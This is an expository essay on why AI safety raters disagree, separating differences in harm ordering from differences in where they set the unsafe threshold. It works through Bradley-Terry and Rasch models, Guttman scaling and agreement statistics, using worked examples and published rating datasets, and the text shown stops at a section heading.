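# When raters rank harms alike but disagree on what counts as unsafe

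## Two ways to disagree about what is unsafe

Safety raters judge how harmful an AI system's responses are. The systems are mostly assistants built on large language models. Developers show raters a sample of an assistant's responses and use the judgments to train the assistant, build filters around it and measure how often it responds harmfully. Raters often disagree. Sometimes they disagree about which responses do more harm, but sometimes they would rank the responses identically and differ only over where in that ranking "unsafe" begins. Both kinds of disagreement look the same in a table of labels, where one rater wrote "safe" and another wrote "unsafe".

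### Who rates, and what the ratings are for

Much of the early public data came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to coax an assistant into saying harmful things. About 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks, so the data set of nearly 39,000 conversations mostly reflects the judgment of a small group. For *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a Peking University project, a contractor started with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' own answers at least 90% of the time. This selection makes the data consistent, but it also favours people who already draw the line between safe and unsafe where the researchers do. Some projects use specialists. At least 736 clinicians in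 more than 28 countries rated medical answers for *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026). Language models increasingly do the rating too, sometimes with a written policy to apply.

The judgments can be used to train a reward model, a separate model that learns to score responses and whose scores then guide the assistant's training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so a severe violation, with a safety score of 0, received a reward of 0 however helpful it was. Developers also use ratings to train safety classifiers, which screen requests and responses once the assistant is in use.

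Raters' safety judgments are also used to evaluate models. Human reviewers recruited by Yuan and colleagues judged 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, compared with 85% for the earlier model o3. Such figures depend on what the reviewers count as unsafe. These reviewers had not seen OpenAI's policy and used their own sense of what was safe.

### Three ways to ask

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two responses and chooses the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers do this after every turn of a conversation, and deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they thought the concept was complex and subjective. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), also from Anthropic, describes an interface where workers could rate the strength of their preference as well. The team discarded every comparison with the weakest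 rating, which probably removed many near-ties.

A rater comparing two responses can give the same answer whether both are fine or both are appalling, so comparisons alone do not show where the rater draws the line. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of preference data, reports that annotators had judged 45% of the preferred responses in BeaverTails, a widely used collection, to be harmful. The clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues also compared answers, and the model they preferred most often had the highest rate of failing grades for harmlessness, 18%. A model near the bottom of the preference ranking failed 6.8% of the time. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clinicians were choosing the better answer overall, not the less harmful one, and the models did not all face the same cases.

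An absolute label marks one response, considered by itself, as safe or unsafe. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected both labels and comparisons. More than 70 crowdworkers checked answers against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Agreement between workers was 81.68% on the labels and only 60.91% on which of two responses was less harmful. This difference doesn't show that they agreed more on what counts as unsafe than on how to rank harms. Many responses are so clearly safe or unsafe that everybody gives them the same label, whereas a comparison can force a choice between two responses that are almost equally bad. The two judgments also weren't independent, because workers saw the labels before they ranked the responses, and the rules placed every safe response above every unsafe one.

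A graded rating places one response on an ordered scale. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) divides unsafe responses into three levels. Minor harm is brief, and a person recovers from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs professional or government intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups, lasts, and takes national or international resources to repair. A classifier the team trained on these grades told safe from unsafe with 93% accuracy and identified the level with 85% accuracy. Yuan and colleagues had reviewers rate responses from 0 to 3 (unsafe, "borderline unsafe", "borderline safe", safe) and counted 2 and above as safe. The *PKU-SafeRLHF* levels tie each grade to a describable consequence, while Yuan's reviewers had to decide for themselves where the border between safe and unsafe was.

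Reducing a scale to two categories also changes how much raters seem to agree. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers grade 1,000 conversations from 0 to 4 for how successful the attacker had been. Agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. It rose to 0.49 when the team recoded 3 and 4 as "yes" and everything lower as "no". Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) write in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* that two-way labels are too coarse to convey how bad a violation is, but that scales are harder to interpret because people use them differently, with some keeping to the ends and others clustering around a favourite grade.

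### Ordering, threshold and noise

We can think of a rater as perceiving how harmful a response is and then comparing that with a personal standard. Mishra and colleagues build their statistical model on a similar split, with one function for the severity a rater perceives and another for the score the rater gives.

Write *h*(*x*) for the harm severity that a rater perceives in response *x*, meaning its position on a scale from harmless to extremely harmful. Write *t* for the rater's threshold, the point on that scale above which the rater calls a response unsafe. The rule is then:

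*x* is unsafe if *h*(*x*) > *t*.

A rater's harm ordering is the ranking of responses by *h*, from least to most harmful. Two raters have an ordering disagreement if they rank at least one pair of responses in opposite order. They have a threshold disagreement if they share an ordering but start counting responses as unsafe at different points in it. A strict rater has a low threshold and counts even slightly harmful responses as unsafe.

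The same rater can also judge the same response differently from one occasion to the next, and this variation is called rating noise. In terms of the rule, *h* or *t* shifts slightly at random each time. The shift matters most for responses near the line, where it can flip a label, and for responses of nearly equal severity, where it can flip a comparison.

Researchers can measure noise directly by asking the same person to rate the same item twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how much AI responses resemble one another, annotators rated some pairs of responses a second time, after a long delay and in reversed order. Each annotator's ratings were highly consistent, but different annotators agreed only modestly on overall similarity (0.373 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement). The task had nothing to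 do with safety, but the result suggests that not all disagreement between people comes from carelessness.

*Noise*, by Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, makes almost the same division for two judges who sentence the same ten offenders. One judge may be tougher on average, which they call level noise. The two may rank the cases differently, which they call pattern noise and consider the largest component in many settings. Either judge may also vary from day to day, which they call occasion noise. They count all three as noise because a sentence should not depend on who hands it down. With safety ratings, the word fits only the day-to-day variation, because a considered view about what is harmful, or about how much harm is tolerable, is not an accident of the moment.

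### Three raters and six responses

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge six responses, r1 to r6, and none of the raters is noisy. Response r1 is a polite refusal, and r2 is general information with a warning. Responses r3 and r4 are demeaning remarks about an ethnic group, and r4 is nastier. Responses r5 and r6 give practical help with a burglary, and r6 gives more detail. Ana and Ben both see harm rising steadily from r1 to r6. Cleo thinks the demeaning remarks are worse than the burglary advice, so her order from least to most harmful is r1, r2, r5, r6, r3, r4. Their labels are as follows.

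| Rater | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Ben | safe | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Cleo | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe |

Ana and Ben agree on four of the six labels (r1, r2, r5 and r6). Ana and Cleo also agree on four (r1, r2, r3 and r4), so Ben and Cleo are equally close to Ana by label agreement. The pattern of flags doesn't show how the two disagreements differ either, because Ana flags everything that either of them flags (the labels are nested in both cases).

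Pairwise comparisons distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. Six responses make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and Ana and Ben give the same answer on all 15. Ana and Cleo agree on 11. They agree on the nine pairs that include r1 or r2, and also that r4 is worse than r3 and r6 is worse than r5. They disagree on the four pairs that match a demeaning remark with burglary advice: r3 and r5, r3 and r6, r4 and r5, and r4 and r6.

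Ben and Cleo agree on two labels out of six, even though each flags two responses as unsafe. Judged only by how often they say "unsafe", they would seem equally lenient.

If Ana agrees to flag only responses at least as bad as r5, her labels match Ben's completely. They would match at any other shared line too, because Ana and Ben order the responses the same way. Cleo can match them only at some lines. All three raters put r1 and r2 at the bottom, so she can apply a line just above r2 exactly as Ana does. But she cannot apply Ben's line, because to flag r5 and r6 she would also have to flag r3 and r4, which she thinks are worse. A disagreement about order leads to different labels when the line has to pass between the responses in dispute.

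Real raters can disagree much as Ana and Ben do. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, four raters' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically.

### What each disagreement calls for

Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of noise. If Ana were noisy and called r3 unsafe 70% of the time, a single judgment would differ from her usual view 30% of the time, while the majority of five independent judgments would match it about 84% of the time. But more ratings would not resolve the disagreement shown in the table, where Ana and Ben would still differ over r3 and r4 after a hundred rounds.

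Neither rater has misread anything, but they disagree about how much harm is too much, and someone has to decide between them. Lowering the threshold blocks more responses that would have done little damage, while raising it lets more damage through. The disagreement with Cleo is about what makes a response harmful, specifically whether contempt for a group is worse than help with a theft, and choosing a stricter or more lenient threshold does not settle it.

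The usual practice is to take a majority vote, as Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. In the example, the vote flags r3, r4, r5 and r6, exactly the responses Ana flagged, although Ben and Cleo flagged only two each. Ben's votes give Ana a majority on burglary advice and Cleo's give her one on demeaning remarks, so the result matches the strictest rater's labels without anyone having decided that it should.

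Oesterling and colleagues sort disagreement by its cause. Raters who misunderstand the task need better training, an ambiguous policy needs clearer wording, and a real difference in values needs deliberation about whose views should count. These causes do not match one-to-one with disagreements about ordering and threshold. In DICES, a data set of 350 conversations that 123 people each rated, some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, even where the assistant had responded well. They were judging the wrong thing, which can change the ordering. Others objected when the assistant changed the subject instead of correcting the user. They could have a lower threshold for a fault that everyone considers small, or they could believe evasion is a graver fault than others think, and a safe-or-unsafe label cannot distinguish the two. Language models used as raters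 also disagree. When five of them labelled responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, any two conflicted on 10 to 20% of the items.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that expert raters disagreed most about responses that touched on suicide and self-harm. Their ratings deviated by 0.598 points on average where a response risked supporting suicidal thoughts, against 0.461 for attention deficit disorder. The paper suggests that clinicians tolerate different amounts of risk and also hold different views on how directive an AI should be. Different tolerance for risk would be a threshold disagreement. Different views on directiveness could change which of two responses looks worse, which would be an ordering disagreement. Average deviation can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only how far apart the ratings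 are.

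## Why pairwise comparisons do not show where the line falls

Ana and Ben gave the same answer to all 15 pairs, although Ana flags four of the six responses and Ben flags two. Any two noise-free raters who share an ordering would also agree on every pair. To compare *x* with *y*, a rater only has to check whether *h*(*x*) is greater than *h*(*y*). This check doesn't involve the threshold *t*, so Ana could move her line anywhere on the scale without changing any of her comparisons.

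The line can fall in seven places among six responses, from below r1, where everything counts as unsafe, to above r6, where nothing does. Seven raters who shared Ana's ordering but each drew the line in a different place would give identical answers. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the 15 pairs already include every possible one, and a seventh response would only add six more pairs on which all seven raters agree.

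For some purposes this is an advantage. In *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (2023), Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues call the differences between raters' lines "diversity in threshold" and recommend comparisons because they remove it. In their simulations, comparisons usually led to better classification than a majority vote on labels. But to turn comparisons into labels they had to draw a line, and they drew it at the average item in the collection. Under that rule, adding worse comments to the collection can change a comment's label from toxic to non-toxic.

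### Scores without a zero

Real raters are noisy, so reward models rely on a statistical model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each item *i* has a score θᵢ, which here stands for its harm severity. The chance that a rater picks *i* over *j* as the more harmful is

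P(*i* over *j*) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

The function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

If we add the same constant *c* to every score, the difference becomes (θᵢ + *c*) − (θⱼ + *c*), which is still θᵢ − θⱼ, so every probability stays the same. No set of comparisons, however large, can distinguish the old scores from the new ones. Statisticians therefore choose the constant by convention. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) gives the two usual choices, picking a reference item or making all the scores sum to zero. Neither depends on what raters consider acceptable.

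Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons give the distances between items as well as their order. If raters pick *i* over *j* 73% of the time and *j* over *k* 88% of the time, then *i* is one point above *j*, and *j* is two points above *k*. Similarly, a surveyor can know the height differences between hills without knowing how far any of them is above sea level. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether a true numerical reward exists at all, beyond the ordering, when the only evidence is comparisons. On that view, the distances come from the Bradley-Terry assumption, but on either view the comparisons do not show where the threshold is.

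A reward model is trained to find scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, and that probability depends only on the differences between scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the scores are therefore fixed only up to a constant. The problem is a bit worse with language models, because raters normally compare responses to the same prompt. We could add 10 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtract 3 from every response to another, and the scores would fit the data equally well. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so its scores probably don't shift that freely. Still, comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't show whether a score of 1.5 on one prompt means the same amount of harm as 1.5 on another.

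This matters when a system has to decide whether a response is good enough to show. Rho and Lee (2025, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*) studied a common method that generates several responses and returns the one with the highest reward. If all the responses are bad, it returns the least bad one. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable responses the method let through more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32.

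To fix this, they let labellers reject every candidate. Rejection counts as another option, with its score fixed at zero, so a response's reward is the log-odds of labellers choosing it over rejection. A positive reward means labellers would typically accept the response. With a cutoff tuned for caution, the method reduced false acceptances by 70%.

The new zero depends on how often labellers reject, so it is valid only if the data keep that frequency. Suppose labellers rejected every response in 20% of cases, and a team resampled the data until rejections made up half of the cases. Every reward would drop by about 1.4 under Rho and Lee's formula. A response with a true reward of 1, which labellers prefer to rejection 73% of the time, would end up at −0.4 and count as unacceptable.

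### How the threshold cancels out of labels

Even if we ask raters for safe-or-unsafe labels, which depend on the threshold, we lose the threshold when we turn those labels into comparisons.

Suppose a noisy rater flags response *i* with probability σ(θᵢ − τ), where θᵢ is the response's harmfulness and τ is the rater's threshold. The rater flags a response exactly at the threshold half the time, and flags more harmful ones more often. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, where θ is a candidate's ability and τ is the difficulty of a test. Here the response is the candidate, and it passes when the rater flags it. A strict rater has a low τ, so they correspond to an easy test.

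Let the rater label *i* and *j* independently. The chances of flagging only one of them are

P(only *i*) = exp(θᵢ − τ) / *D*

P(only *j*) = exp(θⱼ − τ) / *D*

where *D* = (1 + exp(θᵢ − τ)) × (1 + exp(θⱼ − τ)) in both cases. Given that the rater flags exactly one of the two, the chance that it is *i* is the first probability divided by the sum of both. *D* drops out, and so does the factor exp(−τ), which appears in every remaining term:

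P(*i*, given exactly one flag) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with no τ in it. Hamilton and colleagues credit the observation to Andrich in 1978.

For example, suppose θᵢ = 2 and θⱼ = 1, a strict rater has a threshold of 0, and a lenient rater has a threshold of 4.

| | Strict rater (τ = 0) | Lenient rater (τ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags *i* | 88.1% | 11.9% |
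| Flags *j* | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| Flags both | 64.4% | 0.6% |
| Flags only *i* | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Flags only *j* | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| Flags neither | 3.2% | 83.9% |
| Chance that it is *i*, given exactly one flag | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The strict rater usually flags both responses in a pair, and the lenient rater usually flags neither. These pairs drop out when we keep only those whose two responses got different labels. In the remaining pairs, the two raters are indistinguishable, except that the lenient one supplies about half as many.

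The strict rater's odds of flagging are 7.4 to 1 for *i* and 2.7 to 1 for *j*. Raising the threshold from 0 to 4 divides both by about 55, so the odds for *i* are still 2.7 times the odds for *j*. Hamilton and colleagues describe a process equivalent to pairwise comparison, a sudden-death shoot-out in which two teams keep taking turns until one succeeds and the other fails. Here, a rater would label both responses repeatedly until exactly one was flagged.

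Statisticians use this cancellation on purpose. Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, estimate the difficulty of test questions without estimating each test-taker's ability. They split each person's answers into random pairs, discard the pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the rest. Each answer goes into only one pair, which keeps the comparisons independent. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) applies a different ranking method to the same kind of pairs and describes the personal parameters as a nuisance to eliminate. In safety rating, the personal parameter is the rater's threshold, so this procedure eliminates it.

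The cancellation is exact only if the chance of flagging follows this particular S-shaped curve. With the bell-curve version, which usually fits data about equally well, the same two responses would give 89% for the strict rater and 95% for the lenient one, instead of 73% for both. So comparisons built from labels can depend slightly on the rater's threshold. Direct comparisons don't depend on it under either model, because the rater doesn't use the threshold to make them.

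Comparisons still reflect how noisy a rater is. A more erratic rater has a flatter curve and picks the more harmful response less reliably, so two raters with the same ordering can produce different choice frequencies. That difference doesn't show which rater is stricter.

### Two pools, one reward model

In a hypothetical example, two pools of raters agree on the harm scores of ten responses, which range from 1 to 10. Raters in the lenient pool have a threshold of 8.6, and those in the strict pool have a threshold of 4.5. Under the flagging rule above, the lenient pool flags about 20% of responses and the strict pool about 60%.

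If both pools compare all 45 possible pairs, each picks response 7 over response 5 as more harmful 88% of the time, because the scores differ by two points. For responses 6 and 5, which differ by one point, each pool picks response 6 73% of the time. The two pools' rates also match on every other pair, so their data differ only by chance. A reward model trained on either pool's data would learn the same scores, with the sign reversed so that less harmful responses get higher rewards.

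The lenient pool calls response 8 safe 65% of the time and the strict pool calls it safe 3% of the time, yet the response gets the same reward whichever pool supplied the data. To use the reward model as a filter, someone would have to choose a cutoff, and the comparisons give no reason to prefer one that blocks two responses over one that blocks six.

The example assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly. If it doesn't, training finds the nearest approximation, which Pukdee and colleagues show gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Two pools of raters with identical preferences could then train different reward models if one mostly compared mild responses and the other mostly compared severe ones. But that difference would come from the choice of pairs, so swapping the pairs between the pools would also swap the reward models.

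### Jigsaw's competition and the coin flip

Jigsaw, a Google team that works on threats to open societies, used pairwise comparisons to deal with raters' personal thresholds. Its first competition on Kaggle, a site for data science contests, had featured comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The organisers wrote that such comments are rarely easy to judge one at a time, and that each person "may have their own bar for toxicity". They had tried to work around this with majority votes, but accepted the criticism that voting discards meaningful information.

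For its fourth competition, in 2021–22, Jigsaw again used comments from those discussion pages. Expert raters saw two comments at a time and marked the more toxic one according to their own idea of toxicity. Contestants built models to score about 14,000 comments, and the organisers compared the scores with several hundred thousand rankings.

The contest rewarded only agreement with the raters' rankings, so a contestant could have added 100 to every score without changing the result. This suited Jigsaw's aim of ranking comments from innocuous to outrageous, but a moderator using the winning model would still have to decide where in the ranking to start removing comments. Comparisons removed the differences in where raters drew the line, but raters still ordered some pairs differently, so no model could have agreed with all of them.

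Jigsaw noticed, however, that people often choose at random when neither comment is toxic. A rater who does this is using a threshold to decide whether to compare the comments.

In the ten-response example, this time with no other noise, a lenient rater who flags only responses 9 and 10 would choose at random in every pair among the other eight, which is 28 of the 45 pairs. A strict rater who flags responses 5 to 10 would choose at random in only six. A reward model trained on the lenient rater would give responses 1 to 8 roughly the same score, while one trained on the strict rater would do so only for responses 1 to 4. The point where the scores start to differ would show each rater's threshold.

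I would not be safe to read every flat stretch as a threshold, though.

Raters also choose more or less at random between two items that seem almost equally harmful, and Narimanzadeh and colleagues build this into their simulated raters. Someone who sees no difference in harm between responses 2 and 6 and someone who sees a difference but doesn't think it matters would both choose at random, so their comparisons would look the same.

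Random choices can also make a lenient rater look careless. The lenient rater above would match the true ordering on 17 pairs and on about half of the other 28, or 69% overall. The strict rater would match it on 93%. A project that required raters to score at least 90% on a test of comparisons would keep the strict rater and drop the lenient one, even though both have the same ordering and neither makes a mistake on pairs that include a response they flagged.

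### Ranking safe responses above unsafe ones

Some projects collect labels first and then require every safe response to rank above every unsafe one, as BeaverTails did. This rule does not bring a consistent rater's threshold into her comparisons, because she already ranks everything she flags as more harmful than everything she doesn't flag. Ana and Ben would each rank the six responses the same way with or without the rule.

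For a noisy rater, the rule still makes no difference on average if labels and comparisons follow the two formulas above. When she flags exactly one response, the rule determines which is ranked as more harmful, and it is *i* with probability σ(θᵢ − θⱼ). When she flags both or neither, she compares them directly and ranks *i* as more harmful with the same probability. The threshold therefore affects how often each case occurs but not the overall probability that *i* is ranked as more harmful.

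The threshold does affect the comparisons if raters label more consistently than they compare. For example, the strict pool might always flag responses 5 to 10 and never flag the rest, but rank neighbouring responses correctly only 73% of the time. Under the rule, response 5 would rank as more harmful than response 4 every time, but response 6 would rank as more harmful than response 5 only 73% of the time. The reward model would learn an unusually wide gap between 4 and 5. With the lenient pool, the gap would be between 8 and 9.

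Using one person's labels to constrain another person's ranking causes a different problem. If Cleo had to follow Ben's labels, she would rank the burglary advice as more harmful than the demeaning remarks, though she thinks the opposite. Her comparisons would then match Ben's on pairs where they actually disagree.

Developers can also build pairs from categorical judgments without asking anyone to compare. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) did this for legal questions. If the supplied documents didn't contain the answer, a response that declined to answer ranked above one that tried, and two responses that did the same thing tied. The paper discarded ties and kept 1,220 of 3,600 pairs across all its rules. Discarding ties has the same effect as in the Rasch example, where the cases with two flags or none were the ones that distinguished the strict rater from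 the lenient one. Rho and Lee describe a similar loss in the HelpSteer2-Preference data set, where annotators could mark a pair as "Neither response is valid" and the makers excluded those pairs before training.

### Asking which response is better

Thresholds can have a larger effect when raters choose the better response overall. Suppose a user asks how to open a lock without the key, and one response explains how while the other declines. Two raters agree that the explanation is more helpful and slightly more harmful. The lenient rater considers both responses safe and picks the explanation, while the strict rater considers the explanation unsafe and picks the refusal. They disagree on the comparison even though they rank the responses the same way on both helpfulness and harm.

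In 2023, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When crowdworkers instead gave a single overall preference for responses from the project's first round, they agreed 61.65% of the time. The researchers also checked a tenth of the work themselves. They approved at least 90% of it when the questions were separate, but less than 80% when they were combined.

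Different thresholds could explain part of that drop, but so could different priorities. Two raters might agree on how helpful and how harmful each response is, yet disagree about how much extra helpfulness would justify a little more harm, even if neither has a fixed line in mind. The agreement rates can't separate these explanations.

Separating the questions also left a lot of disagreement. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so 66.53% agreement is not very high. That figure seems to refer to the harmlessness comparisons. If so, different thresholds shouldn't explain much of the remaining disagreement. The raters either ordered the responses differently, judged inconsistently, or chose at random when both responses looked harmless.

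### What the clinicians preferred

The clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues also chose which answer was better overall, and their preferences were a poor guide to safety. Across the twelve models with published results, the rank correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is close to zero. (The paper reports −0.64 beside one of its charts, but the listed failure rates don't reproduce it.) The weak correlation could mean that clinicians ranked harms differently when they compared answers, that they cared about other qualities, or that the comparisons didn't record how harmful each answer was in absolute terms.

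Clinicians' choices between two answers often didn't match their harmlessness grades, but a different ordering of harm explains very little of this mismatch. The clinicians graded each answer from −2 to 2, and 5,162 comparisons had harmlessness grades for both answers. In 46.0% of these, the chosen answer was graded no higher than the other. Clinicians chose the answer they had graded as less harmless in only 4.0%, so about 42% were ties. Some ties may conceal small differences, since the scale has only five grades. These figures compare each clinician's choices with the same clinician's grades, so they don't show whether different clinicians would order the answers alike.

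Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did, with scores of 0.588 and 0.551 on a measure where higher means better prediction. Whether an answer refused or referred the patient elsewhere made almost no difference. Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but that label seems slightly wrong for completeness, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign can hurt a patient. The two groups also overlap heavily. All the features together scored only 0.731, so the clearer and more complete answers must often have been the safer ones too.

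The comparisons also did not measure the absolute level of harm, and asking raters a better question would not have fixed that. The 18% failure rate of the clinicians' favourite model comes from the grades and the researchers' decision to count −1 and below as a failure. Its Bradley-Terry score of 0.82 only places it relative to the other models. If every model's answers became more harmful by the same amount, the failure rates would rise but the preference scores could stay the same.

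Elhassan and colleagues tried to correct the ranking by reversing a clinician's vote whenever the rejected answer had the higher grade for harmlessness or accuracy. After they refitted the Bradley-Terry model, several of the more conservative models moved up. But the corrected scores still do not measure how often the new top-ranked model gives a harmful answer, so readers need the grades to find that rate.

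## What safe-or-unsafe labels reveal

A safe-or-unsafe label depends on both how the rater ranks responses by harm and the threshold at which the rater calls a response unsafe, so a single disagreement could come from a difference in either. When two raters label many of the same responses, the pattern of their disagreements sometimes shows whether they differ in ranking or in threshold.

### Nested labels and crossing pairs

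If two raters rank responses identically and label them without noise, their labels are always nested. Each rater flags everything above some point in the ranking, so the stricter one flags everything the more lenient one does, and perhaps some milder responses too.

A crossing pair therefore rules out a shared ordering. Ben flags r5 but not r3, so only r5 is above his threshold and he must consider it more harmful. Cleo flags r3 but not r5, so she must consider r3 more harmful. This holds wherever their thresholds are. Their labels contain four crossing pairs (r3 or r4 with r5 or r6), and those are the only pairs they would disagree on if asked to compare them.

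Nested labels show that a single ordering could have produced both sets of labels, but they don't prove that the raters share one. Ana's and Cleo's labels are nested, yet the two raters order the responses differently. Of the 720 ways to order six responses, 48 fit Ana's labels, and eight of those also fit Cleo's. Ana's actual ordering is not among the eight.

The test works best on raters who flag about equally often. If two raters flag the same number of responses but their labels differ at all, they must produce a crossing pair, since each has flagged something the other hasn't. But a rater who flags nearly everything can disagree with a lenient rater about most of the ranking without producing a crossing pair.

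### Guttman's scale

In 1944 the sociologist Louis Guttman turned this idea into a method for analysing surveys. He made a chart with a row for each type of person and a column for each possible answer, then reordered both until the marks formed a parallelogram. Rasch Measurement Transactions' *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998) quotes his claim that this pattern is "necessary and sufficient" for yes-or-no answers to depend on a single quantity. With six responses, a rater can produce 64 sets of labels, but only seven fit any given ordering. "Sufficient" has the same limit as before, because Ana's and Cleo's labels fit the pattern even though the two raters don't share an ordering.

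With enough raters, differences in threshold help reveal the ordering. Suppose seven raters share Ana's ordering and each uses a different one of the seven possible thresholds. One rater flags r1, two flag r2, and so on, up to six who flag r6. Sorting the responses by number of flags then gives the full ordering. If all seven used Ana's threshold, r1 and r2 would get no flags and the other four responses would get seven each, so the labels would show only two levels of harm.

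The number of flags doesn't show how far apart two responses are in harmfulness. Van Schuur (2003), in *Mokken Scale Analysis*, gives an invented survey of 100 people and six political activities, from running for office, which two people do, to voting for sheriff, which 50 do. Everyone who does one of the rarer activities also does all the more common ones, so the data form a perfect Guttman scale. Ten people go to party meetings and 45 vote for president. The gap is the 35 people who vote for president but don't go to meetings, and it would be just as large if those 35 differed only slightly in how politically active they were. Similarly, the gap between two responses' flag counts is the number of raters whose thresholds fall between them, and many thresholds might fall within a narrow stretch of the scale.

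Flag counts also produce a ranking when raters don't share an ordering, but that ranking may not match any rater's own. Responses r3, r4, r5 and r6 each get two flags in total from Ana, Ben and Cleo, although none of the three thinks those responses are equally harmful. It makes sense to check for crossing pairs before trusting the counts.

Some standard statistical tools give misleading results on this kind of data. Factor analysis is used to find groups of items that people tend to answer alike. Van Schuur ran a version of it on the invented survey, and it split the six activities into three rare ones and three common ones, even though a single scale explains every answer. A team that did the same with safety labels might conclude that raters had two kinds of harm in mind, when they had only flagged some responses much more often than others.

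### Why agreement figures mix the two kinds

Most projects summarise disagreement in one number, which doesn't show whether the labels are nested. Suppose two pairs of raters each label 100 responses. Rater A flags 20, and rater B flags the same 20 plus 20 more. Raters C and D flag 30 each, with 20 in common. Each pair disagrees on 20 responses, but only A and B's labels are nested.

| | A and B | C and D |
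|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 20 | 20 |
| Only the first rater flags | 0 | 10 |
| Only the second rater flags | 20 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 60 | 60 |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Crossing pairs | 0 | 100 |

Cohen's kappa corrects the rate of agreement for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept the same number of flags but scattered them at random. A flags 20% and B flags 40%, so by chance they would both flag 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of responses and both pass 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. That makes *p*ₑ 0.56 and kappa 0.24 / 0.44, or 0.55. For C and D, *p*ₑ is 0.58 and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or 0.52. Anyone reading these figures would think the two pairs of raters had much the same problem. But a single shared line could settle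 everything between A and B, while C and D, if neither is noisy, rank 100 pairs of responses in opposite order.

The two cases differ in how the 20 disagreements divide. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the two cells where one rater flags and the other doesn't. If neither rater were stricter, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and all 20 would go the same way only about twice in a million times. B alone flagged all 20 of the items on which A and B disagreed, so B is almost certainly stricter than A. C and D split ten to ten, which gives no sign that either is stricter.

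McNemar's test detects a difference in how often two raters flag, but it doesn't show that they share an ordering. If the 20 disagreements had split 16 to 4, the test would still have found that one rater was stricter, and there would also have been 64 crossing pairs. A coefficient that van Schuur credits to Loevinger is more useful for this. It compares the number of labels that break the nested pattern with the number we would expect by chance:

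*H* = 1 − (observed violations) / (expected violations).

For two raters, a violation is a response that only the more lenient one flags. A and B have no violations, so their *H* is 1. C and D flag equally often, so either can count as the more lenient one. They have 10 violations, compared with 30 × 70 / 100 = 21 expected by chance, so their *H* is 0.52. *H* therefore differs clearly between the two pairs of raters, while kappa is nearly the same for both.

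### Judges who voted on the same cases

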